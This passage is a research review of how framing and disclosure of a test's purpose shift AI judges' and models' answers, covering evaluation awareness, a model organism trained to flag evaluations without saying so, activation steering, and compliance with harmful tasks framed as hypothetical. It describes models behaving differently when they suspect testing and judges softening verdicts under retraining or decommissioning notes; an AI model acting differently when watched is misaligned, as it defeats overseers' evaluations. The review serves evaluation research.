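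The notes don't indicate whether any particular reply is harmful, which may be why most of the changes were modest. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested cues that did include a claim about the case at hand, using judges that inspect the records of AI agents' work. Telling the judge that a certain kind of failure was present influenced it far more than asking it to check for that failure. Claims of failure also overturned more correct verdicts than claims of success on four of five datasets, so cues do not always make judges more lenient.

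### The same verdicts in log-odds

Borderline replies started closer to 50 per cent than the others, so even an equal shift in log-odds across all replies would have moved them furthest in percentage points. Gupta and colleagues do not convert their rates to log-odds, so the log-odds figures in brackets are a new calculation from their published HarmBench percentages. The figures outside the brackets are changes in percentage points. Refusals are left out because their rates were too close to zero.

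| Judge and frame | Safe | Borderline | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, retraining | −2.7 (−0.34) | −6.0 (−0.26) | −1.3 (−0.30) |
| Qwen2.5-72B, decommissioning | −2.7 (−0.34) | −5.3 (−0.23) | −4.0 (−0.74) |
| Qwen2.5-72B, deployment | −2.7 (−0.34) | −4.0 (−0.17) | −4.0 (−0.74) |
| DeepSeek-R1, retraining | −3.4 (−0.49) | −7.1 (−0.34) | −3.7 (−0.18) |
| DeepSeek-R1, decommissioning | −3.9 (−0.58) | −2.3 (−0.11) | −0.3 (−0.02) |
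| DeepSeek-R1, deployment | −1.3 (−0.16) | −9.8 (−0.49) | +0.5 (+0.03) |
| DeepSeek-V3, retraining | −2.0 (−0.18) | −6.0 (−0.26) | −4.7 (−0.36) |
| DeepSeek-V3, decommissioning | −0.7 (−0.06) | −5.3 (−0.23) | +2.7 (+0.25) |
| DeepSeek-V3, deployment | +1.4 (+0.11) | −7.3 (−0.33) | −5.3 (−0.41) |
| Average | −2.0 (−0.26) | −5.9 (−0.27) | −2.2 (−0.27) |

On average, the borderline tier moved nearly three times as far as the others in percentage points, but almost exactly the same distance in log-odds. A uniform shift in log-odds would produce this pattern, so the HarmBench averages support claim 1 but not claim 2.

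Data this noisy don't guarantee averages that agree so closely, and the individual rows vary a good deal. Qwen2.5-72B's shifts look uniform under the retraining frame. Under the other two frames, its verdicts on plainly harmful replies moved most in log-odds, the opposite of what claim 2 predicts. Only DeepSeek-R1 under the deployment frame clearly fits claim 2, with a shift of −0.49 on borderline replies and much less on the rest.

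Each of these figures depends on very few changed verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B's shift of −0.30 on harmful replies comes from calling 142 of 150 unsafe instead of 144, and one more changed verdict would have made it −0.43. For DeepSeek-R1 under the deployment frame, the shifts on borderline and harmful replies differ by 0.51. A rough calculation that treats all verdicts as independent gives this difference a standard error of 0.37, so it could easily be due to chance. The true standard error should be smaller because the judge read the same replies both times, but how much smaller depends on how consistently it judged each reply. The DeepSeek-R1 row is also the most striking of nine, and one row out of nine will often look striking by chance.

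Even if the difference is real, ambiguity may not explain it. Under the neutral frame, DeepSeek-R1 called only 73.5 per cent of the harmful replies unsafe, so that tier was ambiguous to it too. By the p(1 − p) rule, a uniform shift would have moved the two tiers by nearly the same number of points, but the unsafe rate fell by 9.8 points for borderline replies and rose by 0.5 for harmful ones. If so, DeepSeek-R1 would have become more lenient about borderline content in particular, rather than about all content that was ambiguous to it.

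Rates for whole tiers also don't show how confident a judge was about any one reply. Each judge gave one verdict per reply and frame, and Gupta and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature zero, at which a model nearly always repeats its answer. A rate of 38.7 per cent means that the judge called 58 of 150 replies unsafe, whether it was unsure about all 150 or confident about each one.

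This affects the conversion to log-odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge would call half the replies in a tier unsafe 95 per cent of the time and the other half 5 per cent of the time. A push of −1 in log-odds on every reply lowers those rates to 87.5 and 1.9 per cent, and the tier's overall rate from 50 to 44.7 per cent. The overall rate therefore changes by only −0.21 in log-odds. If the borderline tier was more of a mixture than the others, the table understates the push on it, and claim 2 could be true. The probabilities that the judges assigned to the two verdicts would have shown whether this was so, but Gupta and colleagues had no access to them.

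### Refusals that the judge found ambiguous

The designers meant refusals to be clear-cut cases, and they were on HarmBench but not on MT-Bench. MT-Bench questions are harmless, so refusing to answer one protects nobody. DeepSeek-V3 called 55 per cent of these refusals unsafe under the neutral frame.

| DeepSeek-V3 on MT-Bench: replies called unsafe | Neutral | Retraining | Decommissioning | Deployment |
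|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Borderline | 73.8% | 66.3% | 67.5% | 61.3% |
| Refusals | 55.0% | 63.8% | 66.3% | 58.8% |
| Harmful | 98.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

On MT-Bench, Claim 1 holds up better when ambiguity is measured by the judge's own uncertainty than by the designers' labels. The decommissioning note moved a tier the designers had labelled clear-cut by 11 points, almost twice as far as the tier they had labelled ambiguous. Judged by baseline rates, however, refusals were the most ambiguous tier, and the two tiers in the middle of the scale moved furthest under every note.

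The refusals also moved in the opposite direction from the borderline replies. Qwen2.5-72B showed the same split under the retraining and decommissioning notes, with "unsafe" verdicts rising from 77.2 to 82.9 per cent for refusals and falling for borderline replies. Because the two moved in opposite directions, the shift is not uniform on any scale. The most likely cause is that "unsafe" has no clear meaning when the question is harmless, so a judge may take it to mean that a reply is bad. If so, the notes made judges more tolerant of flawed answers and less tolerant of useless ones. DeepSeek-R1 appears to show much larger swings on MT-Bench, including a 30-point fall, but its results there cover only 9 to 13 replies each.

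*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) found a similar mismatch between labels and uncertainty by asking for each judgment ten times. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after a run of earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". In 79 per cent of the cases Temkit labelled ambiguous, the model gave the same answer every time in a fresh conversation.

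The earlier verdicts had a larger effect on items where the models' baseline answers were less consistent. The net shift was 13.5 percentage points on the most uncertain items, 9.2 on slightly uncertain ones and 4.1 on items where the baseline answers all agreed. Earlier verdicts are conversation history, not a purpose, so this supports claim 1 only by analogy. It does not support claim 2 even by analogy, because a model that gave ten identical answers might still give the other answer 3 per cent of the time. If so, a rise to about 7 per cent would be 0.89 in log-odds, more than the 0.55 of a rise from 50 to 63.5 per cent.

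*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) also sorted its scenarios, but by how ambiguous the moral choice was. The study added distractors, such as negative or neutral material with no moral bearing on the choice, and answers generally shifted more on the ambiguous scenarios. The exception was a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Negative distractors lowered its probability of following the moral rule by about 30 per cent even where the right choice was fairly clear.

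### Telling a model only what a score is for

*Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (Cao, Jiang and Xu, 2026) disclosed only a purpose, whereas the notes in *Context Over Content* also include consequences. The study gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, transcripts of earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. The model scored the business sentiment in each transcript from −1 to 1. One version of the prompt added a sentence stating that the score would later help to predict the company's monthly stock return. The sentence did not specify which scores anyone hoped for or what consequences the scores would have.

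To measure the effect, Cao and colleagues ranked the companies in the S&P 500 index by score each month and compared the returns of the top and bottom fifths. They did this separately for the months before and after October 2023, when the model's training data ends.

| Gap in monthly return between the top and bottom fifths | Purpose not disclosed | Purpose disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training data ends | 1.07 points | 1.55 points |
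| After the training data ends | 2.24 points | 2.27 points |

Disclosure made the scores better predictors only for months the model could have read about in training. Cao and colleagues infer that the disclosure led the model to draw on patterns it had learned about later returns, even though its task was to assess the transcript. Scores of how much competition a company faced showed a similar pattern when the model was told the scores would help predict earnings.

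"Business sentiment" is vague, and the extra sentence suggests that it means whatever helps to predict the return. This is therefore a good example of a purpose acting as information. The sentence gives no obvious motive for a high or low score, since it makes neither look better.

The result does not bear on claim 1, because Cao and colleagues do not report how far the scores moved or sort the transcripts by how mixed the news was. It bears on claim 2 only indirectly. Because they worked with ranks, a sentence that raised every score equally would not have changed their results. The disclosure must have changed the ranking of some transcripts, so its effect was not uniform on any scale. But the transcripts that changed rank may have been those whose later returns the model knew something about, not necessarily the ambiguous ones.

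The later months also don't show that the model ignored the sentence, because the disclosure could have moved scores just as far after October 2023 without making them better or worse predictors. To test claim 2, an experimenter could score each transcript many times without the sentence, then check whether adding it changes the least stable scores most.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* also disclosed a purpose without sorting its cases into clear and ambiguous ones. Twenty models read 32 scenarios and rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Telling them that the test concerned alignment with human values lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell.

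When ratings are near zero, the features of a scenario have little room to change them, so the study rescaled each model's ratings before comparing the features' influence. A high chance of success raised willingness by 1.14 standard deviations without the disclosure and by 0.79 with it. The influence of public support at home fell from 0.60 to 0.30, while that of heavy civilian casualties barely changed.

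The disclosure therefore weakened particular reasons for going to war. It should have affected a scenario in which victory was likely and the public favored war more than one in which neither was true, regardless of how ambiguous each scenario was. Every model rated every scenario ten times without the disclosure, so the data needed to sort scenarios by baseline rating should already exist.

### Personality tests that models recognise

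Before anyone tested judges this way, researchers had noticed that models present themselves more favourably on a personality test once they recognise it. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave several models a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits, split across separate conversations, and varied how many questions each one contained.

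When GPT-4 answered one personality question at a time, its average scores stayed fairly close to the middle of the five-point scale. With 20 at a time, its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the average change was 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five questions more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey, while showing it only one question, had about the same effect as showing it five questions.

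This was early evidence that models can work out a test's purpose and that guessing it can change their answers as much as being told. It isn't evidence for or against either claim about clear and ambiguous items, because Salecha and colleagues report averages for whole traits. An average near 3 could come from a model that always chose the middle answer or from one that chose answers at both extremes.

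A similar study of nine newer models suggests that the shift depends on whether one answer obviously looks better than the others. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, told models either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. This instruction doesn't disclose a test's purpose, but it gives the model the same motive that recognising a test might. The instruction changed the models' scores greatly when they rated 60 statements one by one, but much less when they compared the same statements in pairs that were almost equally flattering. A model trying to make a good impression has no obvious choice in such pairs. The same distinction separates obvious from subtle items on human personality tests.

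*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on AI agents. Some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. Another appeared whenever the agent lacked solid knowledge of the answer, and only then, but disclosing the test's purpose did not trigger it.

### A design that could test claim 2

The study in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) has most of the features a proper test needs. Burnat and Davidson present each request as part of a safety evaluation, as a live message from a user or as a standalone request, and they analyse the results in log-odds. Their items range from harmless to openly harmful requests, with a group of ambiguous cases, such as a question about which household chemicals release toxic gas when combined.

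So far they have published only a pilot with 20 items, and they do not report the ambiguous group separately. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct refused 47.5 per cent of the standalone requests and 59.3 per cent of those in the evaluation frame, a shift of 0.48 in log-odds. Other models refused 7 to 20 percentage points less in the evaluation frame than in the live one. Pooling models that shift in opposite directions could hide the shifts, as averaging over helpful and resistant volunteers can. However, most of the differences between models were no longer significant when a different model classified the replies.

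The planned version has 480 items, 120 of them in the ambiguous group. It will also grade items by how often a reference model refuses them under the neutral frame, before any other frame is applied. A request that is difficult for one model may be easy for another, so testing claim 2 would require grading the items separately for each model. Burnat and Davidson could then compare the shift in log-odds on ambiguous requests with the shift on clear-cut ones under the same disclosure.

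## When disclosure changes answers on clear-cut cases

Raising the probability of an answer from 1 per cent to 50 per cent takes a shift of about 4.6 in log-odds. That is twelve times the average effect of telling people an experiment's hypothesis, so an effect of ordinary size will not overturn a clear-cut answer. A disclosure can still overturn one if it changes what the respondent believes about its situation, or if the respondent has learned to behave differently in tests.

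### The frame can change what the act is

Two early researchers reported that people under hypnosis would pick up a dangerous snake, take a coin out of concentrated acid with their bare fingers and throw the acid at an assistant. When the same people were awake and heard what the tasks involved, they recoiled. Hypnosis seemed to have made them do things they would almost certainly have refused to do awake.

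Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, pointed out that the earlier work had made only informal attempts to show that participants saw the acts as dangerous. When they repeated the procedure, participants who were not hypnotised also performed the acts. These participants assumed that responsible experimenters would not let anyone get hurt. They were probably still unwilling to burn their hands, but did not believe the experimenter was asking them to.

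The main comparison involved only twelve people, who weren't told the purpose of the experiment. They also differed from the people who had refused earlier in more than knowing they were in an experiment, because the earlier group only imagined the acts and didn't face a request in a laboratory. Still, few findings show so clearly that knowing "this is an experiment" can reverse a seemingly settled answer.

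The same thing could happen in the labelling task. Suppose the added line says that the chatbot's owner is testing a filter, and that its own employees staged every conversation. The request for help with poisoning a colleague is as explicit as before, but there is no colleague. Let q be the labeller's probability that a conversation is real, r its rate of "unsafe" labels if it is sure the conversation is real, and s its rate if it is sure the conversation is staged. As with the strict and lenient readings of "unsafe", the overall rate is a weighted average:

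p = qr + (1 − q)s

Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is 99.5 per cent and s is 40 per cent for the poison reply, the clear-cut item. If the line lowers q from 0.98 to 0.1, the rate falls from 98 to 46 per cent, a drop of 52 percentage points, or more than 4 in log-odds. The rate for the ambiguous item, the reply with the wrong dose of a child's medicine, stays at 50 per cent because the labeller is as likely to miss the error in a staged conversation as in a real one.

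### Harmful tasks that look hypothetical

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found a parallel in language models. They gave three open models 150 harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript, and a document tool for carrying them out. Each task had two versions, one naming a real institution, such as Stanford University, and the other an obviously invented one, such as "Test University". They counted a task as carried out if the model called the tool.

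They also varied how strongly each model suspected it was being tested. They found an internal signal that distinguished reasoning about being tested from other reasoning, then edited the model's weights to strengthen or weaken that signal.

| Model and institution | Unedited | Test awareness weakened | Test awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ-32B, invented | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
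| Qwen3-32B, real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, invented | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version), real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version), invented | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

The invented name nearly doubled the share of tasks that each unedited model carried out. But the name is part of the request, so changing it changes the test item as well as the framing. A forged transcript from a university that does not exist is also less harmful than one from a real one, so the models may have been right to treat the two requests differently.

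The edits did not change the requests, and they had opposite effects on different models. Strengthening test awareness made QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 carry out more harmful tasks, while weakening it made Qwen3 carry out about twice as many. A likely reason is that the edits affected both the idea that the user is testing the model, which is a reason to behave well, and the idea that the scenario is not real, which is a reason to consider the task harmless.

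Both thoughts appear in Qwen3's reasoning. In one case, the reasoning included a reminder to make clear that the example was hypothetical, and the model then wrote a fake product endorsement by Dwayne Johnson, a real person. In another, the reasoning mentioned that the user might be testing the model's ethics, and the model then declined to write a script for manipulating reviews of a "Test Electronics Store".

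These results show that the framing affects answers, but not that it overturned clear-cut ones. Each model answered each version of a task once, at temperature zero, so we can't tell whether a refusal that flipped had been nearly certain or only slightly more likely than compliance. The edits also made no significant difference when the models replied to harmful requests in text instead of using a tool. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that changes are harder to detect in long replies because these often comply only in part.

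*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports a smaller effect of hypothetical framing. Across 2,587 pairs of requests, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 flatly refused 16.5 per cent of the real versions and 10.7 per cent of the hypothetical ones. But full compliance barely changed, rising from 11.2 to 11.4 per cent, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous replies.

The same study put 200 harmful requests to 35 models under several frames. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the original requests. Adding that "this is a real situation" lowered the figure to 12.2 per cent (a drop of 0.46 in log-odds), and adding that a grader would assess the response lowered it to 13.2 per cent (a drop of 0.37). The first frame suggests real use and the second announces a test, but both imply that someone will act on the answer. Calling the situation hypothetical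 raised compliance in some models, by 30 percentage points in Qwen2-7B.

Such large effects were the exception, and only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and frame differed significantly from the original. The study also ran 120 harmless requests, which are clear-cut cases, but it used identical prompts each time to measure random variation between runs. The results therefore don't show whether a frame would have changed the answers.

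### A learned policy for tests

A respondent might answer differently in a test because it was trained to, even if it believes the request is real and sees nothing unclear in it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model like this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. In this field, a model organism is a model that researchers train to have some property so that they can study it.

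In one study, researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about X100, a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to add the sign without mentioning tests in its reasoning. The researchers then told the model it was an X100 model and gave it questions from existing benchmarks, either alone or with one added statement about the situation.

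| Questions | Nothing added | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| SG-Bench (harmful requests) | 1.5% | 97.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The figures are the percentages of answers that contained the sign. With no statement added, the model almost always used the sign on MMLU and almost never on SG-Bench, and a single statement could reverse either pattern. BBH, the most ambiguous set, changed less than the clear-cut sets. The denial lowered its rate by 62 percentage points, compared with almost 100 for MMLU. In log-odds, the drops were about 5 for BBH and 13 for MMLU, although the MMLU figure is imprecise because its rates with and without the denial are so close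 to 0% and 100%.

So claims 1 and 2 are both false for this respondent. An average of 99.7 per cent allows for very few uncertain answers, unlike the mid-range averages for borderline replies in *Context Over Content*.

This switch depends on whether the model treats the question as part of a test, and has little to do with how ambiguous the question is. Exam questions look like a test, so the model treats them as one without being told, but stops when it is flatly told that they are not. The statement about deployment has little effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

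However, the switch controls a meaningless symbol, and nothing in the model's earlier training opposed it. A switch that turned off refusals would have to overcome training that favours them. The switch also barely carried over to unfamiliar settings. In tasks where the model acts as an agent inside a company, telling it about the evaluation raised the rate only from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. The experiment shows that a model can have a policy for tests that flips near-certain answers, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary models have one.

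There is some evidence that ordinary training pushes models toward having a separate policy for tests. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, compared three successive versions of the open model OLMo 3. The first two mentioned being tested about equally often. The third, which had also gone through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, mentioned being tested much more often. Feng and colleagues suggest that models learn to anticipate what evaluators reward. A model has to notice tests to have a separate policy for them, but noticing them more often doesn't mean it has one.

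Donnelly and colleagues tested whether three families of methods for reading a model's activations could detect such a policy by predicting when the section sign would appear. The best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four benchmarks, where guessing gives 0.5. None was reliable, even though this model's cues were conspicuous and its behaviour was simple.

### A test of capability or a test of safety

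A model may treat a refusal as a failure if it interprets the test as measuring skill, but as the right answer if it interprets the test as measuring safety.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, collected 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests that often made it mention a test, then classified what the model said the user was testing. The model complied 57 per cent of the time when it described a test of capability, such as following instructions, and 25 per cent of the time when it described a test of safety, such as respecting its limits. This gap of 32 percentage points narrowed to 24 when the researchers steered the model's activations away from test awareness and widened to 46 when they steered towards it.

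The model could suspect the same purpose behind a request and still answer it differently. One request demanded a harmful document in a fixed format. In two responses, the model reasoned that the user might be checking whether it followed the format, but it wrote the document in one and refused in the other.

The gap is only a correlation, because something in a response could lead the model both to think of safety and to refuse. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore took, for each of 52 requests, one response that did not mention a test, and replaced a sentence of the model's reasoning with one of their own that began "Wait, the user might be testing". They then had the model continue from that point 50 times.

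| Rest of the inserted sentence | Share of continuations that refused |
|---|---|
| "my ability to follow complex instructions." | 48.8% |
| "me for capabilities." | 55.9% |
| "me." | 58.7% |
| "me for safety." | 61.7% |
| "my ability to refuse." | 70.7% |

Refusal rates for the first and last sentences differ by 22 percentage points, or 0.93 in log-odds. But "my ability to refuse" nearly names the wanted answer, as an instruction would. The plainer pair, "for capabilities" and "for safety", differs by only 6 points and is a better guide to the effect of the purpose itself. Four of the five sentences about capability lowered refusals relative to the general one. The exception, "if I can generate such content", raised them slightly, perhaps because it drew attention to the content.

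The effect behind the 22-point average varied widely between requests. After Zhuang and Aranguri removed the 26 requests that contributed most to it, the other 26 averaged only 2.5 points, so the removed half averaged about 41. Sorting requests by their results exaggerates the contrast, but with 50 continuations per sentence, chance can't explain most of it. A uniform shift could produce the same pattern if the model nearly always refused, or nearly always answered, half of the requests regardless of which sentence it read. This can't be confirmed from the published averages, which don't include refusal rates for each request.

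The effect of a bare announcement is also harder to interpret because "this is a test" may suggest a safety test on some requests and a capability test on others. The two effects may then cancel out in the average, as they can when some volunteers are helpful and others resistant.

### Whether awareness causes the change

Researchers often study the effect of test awareness by strengthening or weakening it inside a model and counting refusals. This only works if the intervention doesn't also affect refusals in some other way.

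Feng and colleagues tested that assumption in QwQ-32B. They looked for neurons that behaved differently in sentences where the model mentioned a test, then held those neurons at their usual level for the rest of its reasoning. This nearly eliminated statements about tests, and the model also refused less. But refusals fell even on questions where the model had not originally mentioned a test. Holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered the refusal rate on those questions from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent, while holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons fixed lowered it only to 54.5.

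They then repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output along a "refusal direction", a pattern of activation that distinguishes refusing from complying. This let them divide the fall in refusals into three parts.

| Source of the fall in refusals | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| Direct effect on the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Unstated awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% |
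| Loss of statements about being tested | 4–10% |

About half of the fall therefore came from interfering with refusal itself. The share for unstated awareness is an upper limit, because it includes any other internal effect of the intervention. The share for the missing statements is the smallest, and could be zero given its margin of error. If these proportions held elsewhere, and suppressing awareness lowered refusals by ten points, awareness would account for at most about five of them. However, Feng and colleagues measured these shares in only one model, and other steering methods may overlap with refusal more or less than theirs does.

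This overlap cannot explain all of the disagreement between studies. QwQ-32B is also one of the models that Abdelnabi and Salem edited. In their experiment, weakening its test awareness made it carry out fewer harmful tasks, whereas Feng and colleagues found that weakening it made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. The two teams used different tasks and methods, but a tester who read only one of the studies would wrongly predict the direction of the effect in the other.

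Results for other models are just as mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards "evaluation" raised its compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and steering it towards "deployment" lowered compliance by the same amount. Donnelly and colleagues summarise some studies in which models that mention a test tend to behave more safely, and another in which inserting or removing such mentions had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models.

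Part of the disagreement may arise because a model's remarks about being tested are a poor measure of whether it believes it is being tested. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut a model's reasoning off just before it mentioned a test and let it continue, it mentioned one again 66 per cent of the time, usually within a few sentences, so deleting the remark had not removed whatever prompted it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared internal signals of a test with what six models wrote, prompt by prompt, and found correlations below 0.19. An experiment that sorts responses by whether the model mentions a test will therefore put many aware responses in the unaware group.

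There is stronger evidence that framing changes a model's behaviour than that test awareness is the reason. Testers can check whether an answer is stable without knowing the reason, but they need to know it if they suppress test awareness and treat the result as the model's behaviour in ordinary use, because the suppression may also have changed that behaviour.

### Clear-cut answers that rest on an assumption

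Claim 2 can't be a general law, though it may hold for disclosures that settle the meaning of a vague word or supply an excuse. If a disclosure changes what the respondent takes to be real, or triggers a policy learned for tests, the size of the shift depends on how much the answer relied on the old assumption. In the staged-conversation example, an item's rate changes only if r and s differ. The bleach reply is harmless in both real and staged conversations, so its rate stays at 1 per cent. The poison reply's baseline rate is equally extreme but changes a lot, so baseline rates alone can't be used to predict which of the two items will shift.

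This makes claim 3 riskier than it looked when small samples were the only worry. Suppose a tester asked Donnelly and colleagues' model the MMLU questions, first with nothing added and then with the statement that this was an evaluation. The rate would rise from 99.7 to 99.9 per cent, and a larger sample would not reveal a larger change. The tester would wrongly conclude that the section sign was a fixed habit. The model already treated the questions as an evaluation, so the disclosure added no information. The statement about deployment would not expose the mistake either, since the rate would still be 98.3 per cent. Of the three statements, only the flat denial would show that the habit depended on being in a test.

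## Choosing test items and measuring how ambiguous they are

A tester can't tell how ambiguous an item is for a respondent just by reading it. *Context Over Content* included refusals that were meant to be clear-cut, but DeepSeek-V3 gave mixed answers on them. Models also gave the same answer every time in most of the cases Temkit had labelled ambiguous. Testing claim 2 therefore starts with measuring each item's baseline rate for that respondent before disclosing anything.

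### Estimating the baseline rate

With a language model, the tester can ask about the same item many times under the neutral frame, each time in a new conversation, and count the answers. Clear-cut items need the most samples, because even if a model gives the same answer n times in a row, the rate of the other answer could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95 per cent confidence.

| Identical answers in a row | Highest plausible rate of the other answer |
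|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten samples are therefore far too few to show that an item is clear-cut. An ambiguous item needs fewer samples than a clear-cut one, since 100 are enough to estimate a rate of 50 per cent to within about ten percentage points either way.

The tester can also calculate the entropy of the answers, as MUSE did. With only two possible answers, entropy is less informative than the rate, because items at 30 and 70 per cent both have an entropy of 0.88 bits. Entropy is more useful when there is a third answer, such as "can't tell", or when the tester wants to know where the uncertainty comes from.

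Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, asked models each question in six forms, using three templates with the two options in either order. If each form counts equally, the entropy of the pooled answers is the sum of two quantities that they measured:

pooled entropy = average entropy within each form + average divergence between forms

Suppose a model marks the reply with the wrong medicine dose unsafe half the time under each of the six forms. It marks the lock reply unsafe every time under three forms and safe every time under the other three. Both replies have a baseline rate of 50 per cent and an entropy of 1 bit. For the medicine reply, all of the entropy is within the forms, because the model's answer varies even when the wording is fixed. For the lock reply, all of it is between the forms, because the answer stays the same under any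 one wording but a small change in wording can reverse it.

One workable way to sort the items is by the baseline rate of "unsafe" labels:

| Group | Baseline rate |
|---|---|
| Clear no | below 5% |
| Ambiguous, below half | 20–50% |
| Ambiguous, above half | 50–80% |
| Clear yes | above 95% |

The gaps keep borderline items out of the comparison between groups. Splitting the ambiguous items at 50 per cent helps to distinguish a respondent who has become stricter from one who is answering more at random. If a disclosure makes the respondent stricter, "unsafe" labels become more common in both ambiguous groups. If it makes the answers more random, those labels become more common for items at 30 per cent and less common for items at 70 per cent. These opposite changes would cancel out in an average over all the ambiguous items.

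People remember their earlier answers, so a tester can't ask one person the same question 100 times. The tester can instead measure how often a whole group gives each answer, but this doesn't distinguish people who waver from people who disagree with each other. Another option is to ask each person about several close variants of the item.

### Using separate samples for sorting and measuring

If a tester sorts items by their answers under the neutral frame, then compares those same answers with the ones given after a disclosure, the answers will seem to change even if the disclosure has no effect. An item can land in an extreme group partly by luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next set of answers. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

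Suppose a labeller's true rate of "unsafe" labels is 90 per cent for 100 replies and 70 per cent for another 100. The tester collects ten labels for each reply and calls a reply clear if all ten are "unsafe" and ambiguous if four to six are. The tester then collects new labels without changing anything. On average, the results would be:

| Group | Number of replies | Rate in the sorting labels | Rate in the new labels |
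|---|---|---|---|
| Called clear | 38 | 100% | 88.5% |
| Called ambiguous | 35 | 55% | 71% |

The rate of "unsafe" labels has risen by 16 percentage points for the supposedly ambiguous replies and fallen by 11.5 for the clear ones. The rise occurred because nearly all of the replies called ambiguous have a true rate of 70 per cent and happened to get few "unsafe" labels the first time. If the tester had added the audit line before collecting the new labels, these changes would look like good evidence that disclosure affects ambiguous items most.

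The remedy is to collect three sets of answers. The tester uses the first only for sorting, then compares a second, also collected under the neutral frame, with a third collected after the disclosure. Some replies will still be in the wrong group, which makes the difference between groups harder to see but doesn't make answers appear to change. It is best to collect the second and third sets over the same period because Scherrer and colleagues note that a company can change a model during a study.

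Even with separate samples, chance can make answers appear to shift. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas under four framings, with 30 samples for each combination. They measured instability as the gap between the highest and lowest rates of endorsing an action across the framings. Even if framing has no effect, this gap is almost always above zero, because four estimates of the same rate rarely agree exactly. With 30 samples per framing, chance alone produces an expected gap of about 19 percentage points for an item with a 50 per cent endorsement rate, but about 7 for one with a 96 per cent rate, so chance makes ambiguous items look less stable.

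To correct for this, Elkins and Chun simulated the gap that would appear if framing had no effect, then subtracted it. The correction lowered Gemini 3 Flash's gap from 18 to 7 percentage points, but it lowered GPT-5.1's only from 18 to 16. All 16 models still moved more than chance would explain.

### Existing sets of items

MoralChoice, which Scherrer and colleagues built to survey 28 models, is the set closest to what a test of claim 2 needs. It has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die. GPT-4 wrote the first draft of the low-ambiguity scenarios, and three human annotators then judged whether one action was clearly better. The researchers developed the high-ambiguity scenarios, each with two unattractive actions, from 100 they wrote by hand.

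These labels describe how the scenarios look to people, and models' answers do not always match them. On the high-ambiguity scenarios, seven models, including GPT-4, split their answers about 80 to 20 on average. On one low-ambiguity scenario, at least seven of the 28 models showed a strong preference for faking a foul in basketball.

Newer models may be even more decisive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) put moral and subjective scenarios to four models six times each and found their answers generally consistent. Six repeats are too few to show that any one scenario is clear-cut for a model, but the result suggests that models may answer consistently even on questions people disagree about.

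For MoralChoice, Scherrer and colleagues collected 60 answers per model for each high-ambiguity scenario and 30 for each low-ambiguity one. A test of disclosure needs more than 30 answers for each low-ambiguity scenario, because a model that gives the same answer 30 times could still choose the other answer almost 10 per cent of the time.

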